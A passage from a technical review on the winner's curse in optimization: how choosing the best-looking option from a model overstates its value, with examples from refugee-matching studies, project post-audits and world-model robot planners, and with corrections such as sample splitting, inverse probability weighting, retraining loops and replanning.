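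*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) derives such a correction for a wide class of decisions. The correction generalizes the Akaike information criterion, which corrects a model's apparent fit for the number of quantities estimated. The usual alternative is cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some of the data, recalculates the decision from the rest and tests it on the part set aside. Leaving out one observation at a time requires $n$ further optimizations, which the formula avoids. In a problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, the formula came close to the true cost of each portfolio rule. The uncorrected average was too low, and five-part cross-validation was too high because it calculated each decision from less data.

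The method needs independent observations, a known cost function and a mathematical description of how the data determine the decision. It also needs data that show what any decision would have cost. Once the baker knows that customers wanted 80 loaves, the baker can calculate the cost of having baked 100. A robot's recordings show only what followed from the actions it took, so the planner has to use its model to predict what would follow from the plan it proposes.

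| Correction | Needs a known selection rule | Needs unbiased estimates | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional inference | Yes | Yes | Normal errors with known variances and correlations |
| Sample splitting | No | Yes, from the second part | Enough data to divide |
| Optimizer's Information Criterion | Yes | Yes, for any fixed decision | A known cost for every decision in every recorded case |

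### Fifty-five papers and four justifications

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examine what happens when the estimates come from a model that is systematically wrong. They study model-based evaluation, in which researchers use a predictive model to calculate how well people would have fared under decisions that nobody took.

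The researchers searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* to see how common the practice is. They used a language model to reduce 875 search results to 111 candidates, then read these and kept 55 papers that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the resulting improvement. Of the 55 papers, 53 used model-based evaluation. Thirty-five of those evaluated the decision with exactly the model used to choose it, and only four trained a separate evaluation model on data they had set aside. Nine gave confidence intervals for the improvement, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimization. The researchers deliberately looked for papers that advertise an improvement, so the proportions may not apply to other research on decisions.

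Many of the papers offered no defence of the method. The others mostly relied on one or more of four justifications:

- The model predicts new data accurately, gives stable results when trained on different samples, and is well calibrated, so that events with a predicted probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time.
- Chance determined the recorded decisions, so people who received different treatments are comparable.
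- The family of models is flexible enough to include the true relationship.
- One model chooses the decision and another, trained on separate data, evaluates it.

Bastani and colleagues construct two examples in which combining these measures is not enough. The combination seems sufficient because random decisions or a flexible model should make the predictions roughly unbiased, and separate data should make the evaluation independent of the choice.

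### Accurate models that promise imaginary gains

In their first example, the model is too simple. Doses range from 0 to 1, and the outcome rises steadily to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. Researchers give random doses to an unlimited number of people and fit a straight line through the origin, with a slope of 0.995. The line's mean squared error is only 0.003, because it is badly wrong for just one dose in a hundred. But choosing the dose with the highest predicted outcome always leads to a dose of 1, where the prediction is 0.995 and the real outcome is 0.

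The usual corrections have no effect here because, with unlimited data, the slope has no sampling error. Conditional inference therefore makes no adjustment, and a second sample gives the same line.

Their second example satisfies all four justifications. Nearly all refugees in the records went to city B and very few to city A. Each refugee has a score $x$, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The refugee's outcome is $bx$ in either city, so moving people between cities can't improve outcomes. The model has one coefficient for the score's effect in both cities and another for any additional effect in B. The records from B determine only the sum of the two coefficients, which is $b$.

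The researchers divide this sum using regularization, a penalty that keeps coefficients small where the data provide little information about them. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the coefficients. Dividing $b$ equally gives a penalty of $b^2/2$, while assigning all of it to the first coefficient gives $b^2$, so ridge regression sets each coefficient to $b/2$. The model's predictions for B are then correct, but it predicts $bx/2$ for A. For a refugee with a score of −1, it predicts an outcome of $-b$ in B and $-b/2$ in A. It therefore recommends A for everyone with a negative score and predicts an average gain of about $0.2b$, although the real gain is zero.

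The model is accurate on the records because hardly anyone lived in A. It is stable because ridge regression divides $b$ in the same way for almost any sample. Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain can persist even as the amount of data grows without limit, but their proof lets the share of refugees in A shrink as the records grow. If that share stayed the same, the records from A would eventually correct the mistake. Whether the result applies to a planner depends on whether additional recordings include more of the unusual plans that its search favours. Recordings of skilled people doing the same task in the same way would not include more of them.

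### Why a second model repeats the error

Suppose that developers train two models on separate halves of the data. For each plan $i$, split the error of model $m$ into two parts:

$$e_{m,i} = b_i + n_{m,i} .$$

The systematic part $b_i$ is the average error that this kind of model would make over all possible training samples. The chance part $n_{m,i}$ depends on the particular sample and averages zero. The false gain survives the split as follows:

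1. The planner searches the first model and tends to choose a plan $c$ for which both $b_c$ and $n_{1,c}$ are high.
2. The second model learns from other recordings, so its chance error $n_{2,c}$ has nothing to do with the choice and averages zero.
3. The second model has the same structure and the same kind of training, so its systematic error for the chosen plan is again $b_c$.
4. The second estimate is therefore too high by the average of $b_c$, which is positive because the search favoured plans with a high $b_i$.

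Smith and Winkler's setting is the special case in which every $b_i$ is zero, so the second estimate would be right on average. If the two parts of the error have equal variance and all 9,000 plans are equally valuable, the first model overestimates the chosen plan's value by 3.8 standard deviations and the second by 1.9. In the dose example, the error is entirely systematic, so the second model repeats it in full.

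Training models on separate recordings is still better than comparing several versions of a model trained on the same recordings, because chance errors from the peculiarities of one set aren't repeated in a model trained on the other. But two models trained on separate halves of the flawed Wall recordings would still both learn the wrong step size.

### Gains in a simulation where none were possible

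Bastani and colleagues then tested the method on a realistic problem, in which resettlement agencies assign arriving refugees to cities with a limited number of places. Researchers have proposed making these assignments with a model that predicts who will find work where. Using model-based evaluation, they have reported employment gains of 22% to 75%.

The simulation copies the published figures for refugees in the United States, with 43 locations. Each refugee's chance of employment is the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Because all the places are filled, every assignment uses the same personal and location effects and gives the same expected employment. For example, if two refugees have effects of 0.2 and 0.6 and two cities have effects of 0.3 and 0.5, the expected number of jobs is 0.8 whichever city each refugee goes to.

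The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 others, repeating the assignment 250 times. With gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model used in the original American study, model-based evaluation estimated gains of around 60%. The false gains were moderate with a regularized logistic regression and with honest random forests, which use different data to build each tree and to calculate its predictions. This ranking isn't a reliable guide to which model to use, because it changed when the researchers changed the simulation's settings.

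They also evaluated the assignments with 250 new models, each trained on a random resample of the original data. The logistic regression predicted at least as large a gain as before, the boosted trees predicted a smaller but still large gain, and the random forests lost most of their false gain. Resamples of the same data share its chance errors, so this doesn't test training on separate data. The evidence that using separate data can also fail comes from the two constructed examples and the argument about systematic errors.

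The simulation shows that the method can report large gains where there are none. Bastani and colleagues say it doesn't show that the gains reported for real refugees were false.

### Estimating the gain without trusting the model

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the team behind the original study before publishing it. The team's reply, *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), estimates the gains from what really happened to refugees. Some refugees had by chance gone to the location that the algorithm would have chosen for them. Inverse probability weighting uses only these matches and gives more weight to unlikely ones:

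$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_{i\in M} Y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i\in M} 1/\pi_i} .$$

Here $M$ is the set of matches, $Y_i$ is 1 if refugee $i$ found work and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the agency would send refugee $i$ to the matched location. A match at a location that receives 2% of refugees gets a weight of 50, so that the matches together represent everyone the algorithm would move.

This method would show that the prediction in the dose example was too optimistic, because the people who happened to receive doses near 1 had outcomes near 0. But it discards most of the data. With 43 locations of equal size, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match.

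The augmented version starts with the model's prediction for everyone and then corrects it with the errors observed among the matches:

$$\hat V = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mu_i(g_i) + \mathbf 1(A_i=g_i)\,\frac{Y_i-\mu_i(A_i)}{\pi_i}\right] .$$

For refugee $i$, $g_i$ is the location the algorithm chooses, $A_i$ is the actual location, and $\mu_i$ is the predicted chance of employment. If the probabilities $\pi_i$ are right, a bad model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

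The table shows Bansak and colleagues' estimates of the gain, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The estimates cover the original study's data and assignments and a newer analysis of everyone the agency placed in 2016. About 34% of the refugees in each group had actually found work.

| Method | Original study | Newer analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own prediction | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
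| Augmented version | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

Bansak and colleagues see no evidence that the original estimates were an artefact of the winner's curse. Across ten variants of the analysis, all 30 model-free or augmented estimates were positive, and most of their intervals excluded zero. But the variants use many of the same refugees, so the estimates are not 30 separate confirmations. The intervals in the table are also wide enough to include the predicted gain, a much smaller one, and in most cases no gain. The reply therefore makes it unlikely that the gain was wholly imaginary, but it doesn't show that the model's figure was accurate.

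A randomized trial in Switzerland supports the approach more directly. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) found an employment gain of 2.2 points overall and 3.9 points among refugees placed after the pandemic. The model had predicted a gain of 3.0 points for that later group.

The two teams also expect regularization to have different effects. Bansak and colleagues suggest that it made their models underestimate how much a good match helps, because it pulls predictions for different locations towards each other. In the example of cities A and B, it made the model predict a difference between the cities where none existed. Either can happen, depending on what the regularization penalizes. If ridge regression in that example had penalized only the additional effect in B, it would have assigned all of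 $b$ to the common coefficient and predicted no gain.

### Plans that nobody has recorded

The model-free estimates rest on three conditions. First, chance must have determined the recorded decisions, at least among people with the same known characteristics, and the researchers must know or be able to estimate the probabilities. Second, every decision the new rule makes must have had some chance of occurring in the records. Third, one person's placement must not affect another's outcome. Bansak and colleagues could argue for the first condition because the agency had assigned refugees without regard to their expected employment. The second holds because the algorithm chooses among locations already in use.

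A planner usually fails the second condition. Suppose the recorded robot chose at random among four moves at each of 25 steps. The probabilities are known exactly, but a given plan would turn up about once in $10^{15}$ recordings. With continuous movements, no recording will match a plan exactly. If the demonstrators were human, nobody knows the probabilities of their moves either.

Overlap improves if the planner stays close to the recorded behaviour. If the planner and the recorded behaviour have a 90% probability of agreeing on each step, they agree on all 25 steps in 7% of cases, so 1,000 recordings would give about 72 matches. At 50% agreement per step, a match would occur about once in 34 million recordings. Reweighting can therefore evaluate a planner that makes small changes to what the robot already does, but not one that finds new ways to do the task. Even then, it estimates the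 planner's average performance over many situations, not the value of a particular plan.

When there are no matches, the augmented estimate still produces a figure, but its correction term is zero, so the figure is just the model's own prediction. Bansak and colleagues' variance formula adds up squared errors over the matches, so it would also give zero. The planner would then report the model's unchecked prediction with an interval of zero width.

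### Conditioning on an adaptive search

A planner's selection rule is in one sense fully known, because it is a computer program. Sood's method covers any known rule if the analyst can work out how likely the rule would have been to select the same option with different data. For a fixed list, the analyst only has to check whether the winner's estimate would still be the highest. But the cross-entropy method uses its scores to generate candidates, so a different estimate for one plan would have led to different candidates.

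The chance variation comes from the recordings used to train the world model. To find out which recordings lead to the same plan, developers would have to change them, retrain the model and repeat the search, perhaps thousands of times. Plans also consist of continuous numbers, so almost any change to the recordings would change the plan slightly. Developers would therefore have to condition on something coarser than the exact plan, such as whether it passes through the door on the left. The correction would still account only for chance errors, not for the model's systematic error.

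Work on protein design comes closer to what a planner needs. A model learns from proteins measured in a laboratory, then proposes new ones that it predicts will be better. In 2022, Fannjiang and colleagues showed how to calculate a prediction interval for such a design using a form of conformal prediction, which bases an interval's width on the model's errors on measured examples. Those errors aren't directly comparable with the error on the new protein, because the model chose that protein. The method therefore weights each measured protein by how likely it would have been to be chosen as the design if the new protein had taken its place in the training data.

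The resulting interval contains the true value with the chosen probability, on average over possible training data and designs, even if the model is systematically wrong. Neither conditional inference nor sample splitting can give as strong a guarantee for a biased model. The method needs the probability that each protein would have entered the training data and the probability that the search would have proposed it. In general, it also has to retrain the model many times, though simple models allow shortcuts.

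A planner could meet part of this requirement by choosing at random, with known probabilities, among its leading plans. It would still need recordings from a known distribution that sometimes produces plans like the chosen one. If the recorded behaviour would almost never have produced that plan, the plan itself gets more weight than all the recordings combined, and the interval includes every possible value.

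## Do post-audits work for a planner?

A post-audit compares a firm's forecasts with the results of projects it has already carried out. The firm then subtracts its average overestimate from the next forecast. In the earlier example of three equally valuable projects, the highest estimate averaged 11.7 million euros, but each project was worth 10 million. After enough such choices, the firm could calculate the average shortfall of 1.7 million from its records without knowing how many projects the analysts had compared or how their errors were correlated. Unlike the statistical corrections, this deduction also covers systematic errors. If the analysts exaggerated every forecast by another million, the recorded shortfall would average 2.7 million.

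The overruns on large transport projects that Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite come from this kind of comparison. They average 27.6%, so a government should budget about 638 million for a scheme estimated at 500 million. The calculation is the same whatever caused the overruns, but the cause affects how long the correction will work. If governments favoured the schemes with the lowest estimates, future overruns should be similar. If promoters understated costs to win approval, they can respond to a standard surcharge by understating them further.

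A deduction calculated from past projects suits the next one only if the projects are similar and the firm still selects them in the same way. Records of railway projects are of little use for estimating the cost of a software system. The firm also has to observe the results, and collecting them takes time. In the three-project example, the error of the chosen project has a standard deviation of 1.5 million, so the average error over 25 completed projects is typically within 0.3 million of the right deduction. A firm that completes one project a year would need 25 years to collect that many results.

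A planner can get results much faster than a firm can. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, timed the simulators for three common tasks. Executing a 25-step plan took about one second on PushT, a block-pushing task, and 4.5 seconds on Wall, where a dot has to pass through a door. A planner could therefore audit 2,500 PushT plans in about 40 minutes and estimate the right deduction ten times as precisely as a firm with 25 projects. The world model needed only 0.03 seconds per plan, which is why the planner searches in it rather than in the simulator.

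### A deduction learned from thirty candidates

Changing a single setting, the search budget, can change how a planner selects plans. Suppose a planner audits its choices among 30 equally valuable plans whose value estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation $s$. It learns to deduct $2.0s$ from the chosen plan's estimate, but this correction is no longer right if the number of candidates changes.

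| Candidates | Right deduction | Deduction learned from 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.85s$ | $1.2s$ too large |
| 30 | $2.0s$ | right |
| 300 | $2.9s$ | $0.8s$ too small |
| 9,000 | $3.8s$ | $1.8s$ too small |

If the options also differ in value, a firm can learn a proportion to deduct instead of a fixed amount. In the earlier example, where true values and errors both had a standard deviation of 2 million euros, the best-looking of 30 projects has an average estimate of 15.8 million and an average true value of 12.9 million. The firm's records are then consistent with both deducting 2.9 million from the estimate and halving its distance from the average project's 10 million. On a list of 9,000 projects, the best-looking one has an average estimate of 20.8 million and an average true value of 15.4 million. Deducting 2.9 million gives 17.9 million, while halving the distance gives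 the correct 15.4 million. Halving is the Bayesian shrinkage of an earlier section, except that the firm has learned the factor from results and doesn't need to know the size of its errors beforehand.

The proportion carries over only because the errors are normal. With the heavy-tailed errors of the earlier comparison, the best-looking of 30 plans keeps about 40% of its apparent advantage. The best-looking of 9,000 has an estimated value of about 17, so applying the same 40% would predict a true value of roughly 7, but the plan is worth only 0.3 on average. Extrapolating is no safer when the search follows its own estimates. On Wall, longer searches kept lowering the predicted cost while the real cost rose, so an audit after 11 rounds would have made a 60-round search look better than it was.

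The planner can avoid this problem by repeating the audit whenever the budget changes, which takes little effort in a simulator. But deducting the same average from every plan, even if that average is correct, leaves their ranking unchanged, so to choose better the planner has to learn which plans its model overrates.

### Retraining on the planner's own plans

A world model can learn this from the same results if developers add the executed plans and their real outcomes to the training data and retrain the model. The next search then uses different predictions and may run into a different error.

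Suppose there are 100 kinds of plan, all equally valuable, and the model's errors for them are independent and normal with standard deviation $s$. Each execution removes the error for the kind of plan executed and leaves the other errors unchanged. The planner's first choice is overrated by $2.5s$ on average, its second by $2.1s$ and its tenth by $1.3s$. It takes about 50 executions to settle on a kind of plan that it doesn't overrate. In practice, one result often corrects many predictions at once, as when a single push reveals the friction, but retraining can introduce errors in predictions that used to be right.

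Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under certain conditions this process leads to good choices. They formalize a practice that was already common among control engineers:

1. The software fits a model to the available data and calculates a policy that has a low cost according to the model.
2. It runs this policy in the real system and records what happens.
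3. It collects about as much data from another source, such as an expert's demonstrations, which they call exploration data.
4. It adds both to the data from all earlier rounds, fits a new model and starts again.

After the last round, the software uses the policy that had the lowest real cost, or picks one of the policies at random for each run. Let $J$ be a policy's expected total cost in the real system, so lower is better, and let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy from any round. Then for every other policy $\pi'$,

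$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \varepsilon_{\text{search}} + c\,K\,(\varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{regret}}) .$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{search}}$ is how much worse than $\pi'$ the search's plans were, on average, under the model it was using. The factor $c$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi'$ takes some action in some situation and how often that combination appears in the exploration data. The constant $K$ converts prediction errors into costs. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the error of the best single model on all the data the loop has collected. The last term, $\varepsilon_{\text{regret}}$, shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue, if the fitting method is suitable.

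In the proof, each policy scores at least nearly as well as $\pi'$ under the model used to plan it. If the policy is much worse in reality, the model must be wrong about at least one of the two. Half of the new data come from running the policy, and the exploration data cover $\pi'$, so the error shows up in the data either way and influences the next fit. The search can find new errors for a while. But with a suitable fitting method, the average error over all rounds approaches that of the best single model, so if an accurate model exists, the planner must eventually stop finding large errors.

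Training once on fixed recordings gives a weaker guarantee, because the bound also contains a factor like $c$ for the planner's policy. If that policy spends a tenth of its time in a situation that makes up one ten-thousandth of the recordings, the factor is at least 1,000. Nobody can calculate this factor in advance, because the policy depends on the model.

The bound is still too loose to certify a particular robot. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the total cost can't exceed 20, but $K$ is 380. To guarantee a cost within 2 of the cost of a policy that the exploration data cover perfectly, the model's average error would have to be below about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 2, even with a perfect search. Developers can, however, use the theorem to decide where to look after a failure. If the searches succeed and the exploration data cover a good policy, continued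 failure means that no model of the chosen type fits all the data, and the developers need a better type of model.

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter that had to hover in turbulence and then fly circles with its nose pointing inwards. With each of three sources of exploration data, the loop did better than training once on the same amount of data from that source. In hovering, the loop eventually did better than the expert controller, which used a model that was accurate only near the intended position. The loop's models were linear, though, and software can calculate a policy for such models far more reliably than CEM can find a plan with a neural network.

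### An audit that didn't help

Parthasarathy and colleagues tried retraining DINO-WM for a planner that follows gradients. In their first method, online world modelling, the planner searches for actions that connect the start and end of a recorded demonstration. A simulator then executes the plan, and the model trains on the states the simulator produces. They used 6,000 such plans for PushT, 500 for a maze and 1,920 for Wall.

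Their second method, adversarial world modelling, works from recorded steps without executing any plans. For each step, it changes the state and action slightly in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict the recorded next state from the altered input. That next state followed from the original action, so the method adds no new information about the world, but it makes the model's predictions change less abruptly when the planner adjusts an action.

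The table gives success rates over 50 test problems per task, with replanning after each block of actions.

| Task | Original model, gradient planner | Retrained on executed plans | Adversarial training | Original model, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

Retraining on executed plans helped only in the maze, while adversarial training helped on all three tasks. The first version of the paper presented both methods as improvements, but the revised version calls retraining ineffective for gradient-based planning. It reports that retraining didn't bring the model's predictions closer to the simulator's results and left the predicted costs as uneven as before, with many poor plans in which a gradient search can get stuck.

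This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires a search that finds nearly the best policy under each model. On PushT, CEM already succeeded 92% of the time with the original model, so the gradient planner's lower rate was largely due to poor search, which auditing predictions doesn't fix. The online method, as the published algorithm describes it, also trained only on the planner's own plans, without an equal share of exploration data. With the retrained model, CEM solved no more PushT problems than with the original, but it solved three more of the 50 mazes and four more of the 50 Wall problems. These differences could all be chance. Lu and colleagues also found no detectable benefit from adding the planner's candidates to the training data.

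An older experiment shows another limit to what a model can learn from real results. *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) used a miniature golf game with images of 20 by 3 pixels. The software has to hit a ball at the right moment, so that the ball knocks down a wall, bounces back and crosses a pit while a sliding cover is in place. The model predicted each pixel from the 7 by 3 pixels around it, although an exact prediction requires 9 by 3. It learned from the real result after every move, but after 1,000 games the software still did no better than random moves would have.

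The model sometimes predicted a stray black pixel next to the ball. No real image contains one, so the model had no training data on what should follow, and further errors soon filled the imagined images. Talvitie replaced some recorded images in the training data with the model's predictions, while keeping the real next image as the target. The model learned that stray pixels disappear, and the software played almost perfectly. The model's predictions from real images were no more accurate than before, and in one variant they were much worse. When the model used the full 9 by 3 pixels as input, ordinary training worked just as well. The method also requires a world without chance, because otherwise the imagined image and the recorded next image might belong to different random outcomes.

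Like this method, adversarial training pairs an altered input with a real result. Both help a model handle the imagined states a planner passes through, which an audit of real states can't cover.

### Replanning as a short audit

Many planners execute only the first part of a plan, observe the scene and search again. Each observation replaces a prediction with a real result. This can make up for a serious error in the model, but the error remains.

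Suppose the goal is 8 units away and the model, like the one trained on the flawed Wall recordings, predicts half the real movement. A plan of five equal blocks that should cover 8 units covers 16, so the dot overshoots by 8. If the planner executes only the first block, the dot moves 3.2 units instead of 1.6 and is then 4.8 units from the goal. The planner then makes a new five-block plan from there. After five rounds, the dot is 0.6 units from the goal, even though the model's predictions have not improved.

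Parthasarathy and colleagues found large gains from replanning. On the Wall task, the original model with a gradient planner succeeded in 10% of cases when the robot executed a single plan and in 80% when it replanned. Part of the gain may come from extra time, since the replanning robot could execute ten blocks of actions, while a single plan has only five.

A planner that replans can therefore have a high success rate even with a bad model. In the maze, CEM's single plans succeeded 90% of the time with the original model but only 62% with the model retrained on executed plans. With replanning, the retrained model did slightly better than the original, 96% against 90%. The retraining used plans from the gradient planner, so the audit covered that planner's choices rather than CEM's. Replanning also makes it impossible to audit a whole plan, because the robot abandons most of it before anyone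 can check the predicted end state.

Replanning doesn't help if the model makes the same error at every step. If a block jams against a corner and the model predicts that it will slide past, the planner may choose the same push again and again. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) therefore also updates the model after each executed block of actions. Each update is a single training step on the five most recent observations and changes only a few layers of the network. It adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each search.

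The update generally helped more where the original model failed more often. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, the gradient planner's success rate rose from 53% to 66%, or to 79% when the update changed the first layer of the predictor instead of the last. With block shapes the model had never seen, the success rate nearly doubled. On ordinary PushT problems, the update raised the success rate for all six combinations of three models and two planners, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. With only 150 problems per combination, most of these gains could be due to chance. In a familiar maze, the update made almost no difference.

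The updates also partly made up for a lack of training data. A model trained on 1,000 recordings of one block shape succeeded in 28% of cases without updates and 61% with them, while a model trained on 16 times as many recordings reached only 44% without updates. But the updates helped only a little when Wang and colleagues changed the colour of the movable block or of the target marker to red, probably because the model used colour to tell the two apart and a small correction couldn't teach it another way to do so.

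Each new problem starts from the original model, so the robot loses what it learned and can repeat its first mistake on every problem. But a few unrepresentative results can't permanently damage the model.

No audit helps with a first step that can't be undone. A robot that drives off a ledge can't replan, and an average over past plans hardly reflects a rare disaster. If one plan in 1,000 breaks the robot, there is a 90% chance that an audit of 100 plans will include no such plan. An auditor would need about 3,000 plans without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, and the result would hold only for the same search budget and the same kind of task. A simulator can run 3,000 trials without damaging the robot, but the audit then checks the world model against the simulator, which may also be wrong about the ledge.

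### Nobody audits the plans that lost

Firms and planners normally observe results only for the options they chose. Suppose project A is worth 10 million euros but is estimated at 12 million, while project B is worth 11 million but is estimated at 9 million. The firm chooses A, learns that projects of this kind are worth 10 million, and chooses A again because B still looks worse. Its forecasts are now correct for the projects it chooses, but it makes a million euros less each time than it would with B.

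Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. The paper suggests that people and organizations often seem averse to risk and change because repeating whatever has worked limits what they can find out about the alternatives. It offers this as an alternative to the usual explanation, which is their character or culture.

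*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) extends the argument to cases where a poor estimate leads the firm to try an option less often, rather than avoid it completely. Suppose two kinds of project are equally valuable, but the first result was 2 million too high for one and 2 million too low for the other. The firm then tries the first kind nine more times and the second kind once more, and these later results are right on average. The average for the first kind is now only 0.2 million too high, while the average for the second is still 1 million too low. The two errors cancelled out at first, but the firm's beliefs are now too pessimistic overall.

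A firm that rejects an opportunity may also lose information it already had. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker who faces a series of uncertain opportunities. Each acceptance makes later judgements more precise, while a rejection returns the decision-maker's information to its starting level. Two firms with the same abilities can therefore judge the same opportunity differently because of their earlier decisions.

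Applying an average deduction to every option makes the pessimism worse. Among three equally valuable projects, the chosen one is overrated by 1.7 million on average, so the other two are underrated by about 0.8 million each. If the firm takes 1.7 million off all three, the rejected projects look 2.5 million worse than they are. Their order stays the same, but the error matters if the firm later compares one of them with an option outside the list.

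The same thing happened in the example with 100 kinds of plan. By the time results stopped falling short of the planner's estimates, it had corrected the roughly 50 overrated kinds, but the other 50 were as underrated as before. This did no harm because all the plans were equally valuable. If some of the underrated kinds had been better, the planner could have missed them, and the audit would still have shown no shortfall.

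The exploration data in Ross and Bagnell's loop address this problem by including actions that the current policy would not choose. If the loop did not keep adding such data, the model may become less accurate on those actions as it is fitted to the policy's own data. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng used the expert's demonstrations only in the first round. In the helicopter tests its performance improved at first and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of demonstrations in later rounds. Even their loop gives only a weak guarantee relative to a policy that the exploration data rarely cover. If a good manoeuvre is 1,000 times rarer in those data than under the policy that uses it, $c$ is at least 1,000.

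A planner with a simulator can test the plans it rejected, whereas a firm can hardly build a rejected bridge just to check the estimate. The planner can return to the starting position and execute its second choice, a random candidate or a demonstration. On PushT, executing 100 rejected plans for one decision would take about a minute and a half. On a real robot, each trial takes time away from the task, and some of the rejected plans are as bad as the model predicts.

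## Can limiting the search restore the conditions of project selection?

A firm chooses from a short list of ordinary projects. A planner could try to do the same by looking fewer steps ahead, stopping its search sooner or considering only plans that resemble the recordings. Each limit makes the planner less likely to find a badly overrated plan, but also less likely to find a very good one.

### Two policies in the wrong order

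*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how far a planner can trust a model's ranking of policies. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from their real values. Suppose a robot earns one point for every step it stays on a narrow bridge, with a discount factor of 0.9. In reality the left lane is safe, while a robot in the right lane has a 10% chance of slipping off at each step. The model reverses the lanes' risks. Keeping left is really worth 10 points and keeping right 5.3, but the model predicts 5.3 for left and 10 for right.

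The paper proves that such pairs are almost unavoidable in large sets of policies. A policy can mix actions, for example by keeping left 70% of the time, so every policy has neighbours that differ from it only slightly. At each policy, there is a direction in which the real value rises fastest and a direction in which the predicted value does. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the model misranks the two policies. If they coincide everywhere, the model ranks all policies correctly. The only other exceptions are cases where all policies have the same real value or the same predicted value. Limiting the search to good policies doesn't help, because the result also holds for the policies within any fixed margin of the best one.

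A finite list has no such neighbours, so an imperfect model may rank it correctly. But even a short list doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, since the bridge example needs only two policies. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues found a more hopeful result for imperfect reward functions. Under mild conditions, every finite list of policies has a substitute reward that isn't equivalent to the true reward but never reverses its order. For instance, the substitute might rate two policies as equal when the true reward ranks one above the other.

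*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this guarantee doesn't carry over to world models. Its counterexample has three policies: one always earns the full reward, one never earns any, and the third falls in between. Every possible model ranks them correctly, so no model can differ from reality in the required way. The counterexample rules out a general theorem, but it doesn't show that short lists are dangerous.

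An exploitable model does not necessarily mislead the planner. If three plans are worth 3, 2 and 1 and the model values them at 3, 1 and 2, the model is exploitable, but the planner still chooses the best plan.

### A horizon for the worst case

A small misranking may not matter, so the paper also defines a relaxed version. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, reality prefers one by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the model's probability and the real probability for any outcome of a single step, over all states and actions. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, no such pair exists as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

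$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2} .$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.909. Making the model ten times as accurate extends the horizon to only about 33 steps. Within the safe horizon, the model's error for any policy is at most $\varepsilon$. By the earlier argument for uniform error bounds, a planner that relies on the model therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$.

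The formula's upper limit on misranking is exact for models like the one in the bridge example, but most models misrank by less. In a three-state example with an effective horizon of ten steps, the limits for two exploitable models were 8.8 and 8.5, while their largest actual misrankings were 0.66 and 4.35.

For the planners described here, the formula gives almost no guarantee. A world model that predicts a single latent state is almost never exactly right, so it assigns probability 1 to an outcome that doesn't occur. That makes $\delta$ equal to 1, and for $\varepsilon = 1$ the safe horizon is only two steps. The proof also covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

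A model's one-step accuracy can be a poor guide to how far ahead it can plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of LeWM on TwoRoom. The version with the least accurate one-step predictions was by far the best long-horizon planner. The version released by LeWM's developers failed 23 more episodes than the best planner and solved only two that the best planner had failed. The versions also differed in how much past context they used, which could explain the result instead.

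### Shorter plans and simpler policies

The idea of restricting a planner because its model is imperfect predates these world models. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) built on a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues that a shorter horizon leaves fewer policies that could be the best. Arumugam and colleagues generated random worlds with ten states and two actions, which allow 1,024 fixed policies. For a given set of rewards, they counted how many policies were the best in at least one world. Their fitted formula gives one policy at a discount factor of 0, the shortest horizon, and about 20 at 0.99.

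They also proved a bound for any restricted set $\Pi$. Let $V_\pi$ be the real value of policy $\pi$, $\hat V_\pi$ its predicted value, and $V^*$ the real value of the best policy of all. If the planner picks the policy in $\Pi$ with the highest predicted value, then

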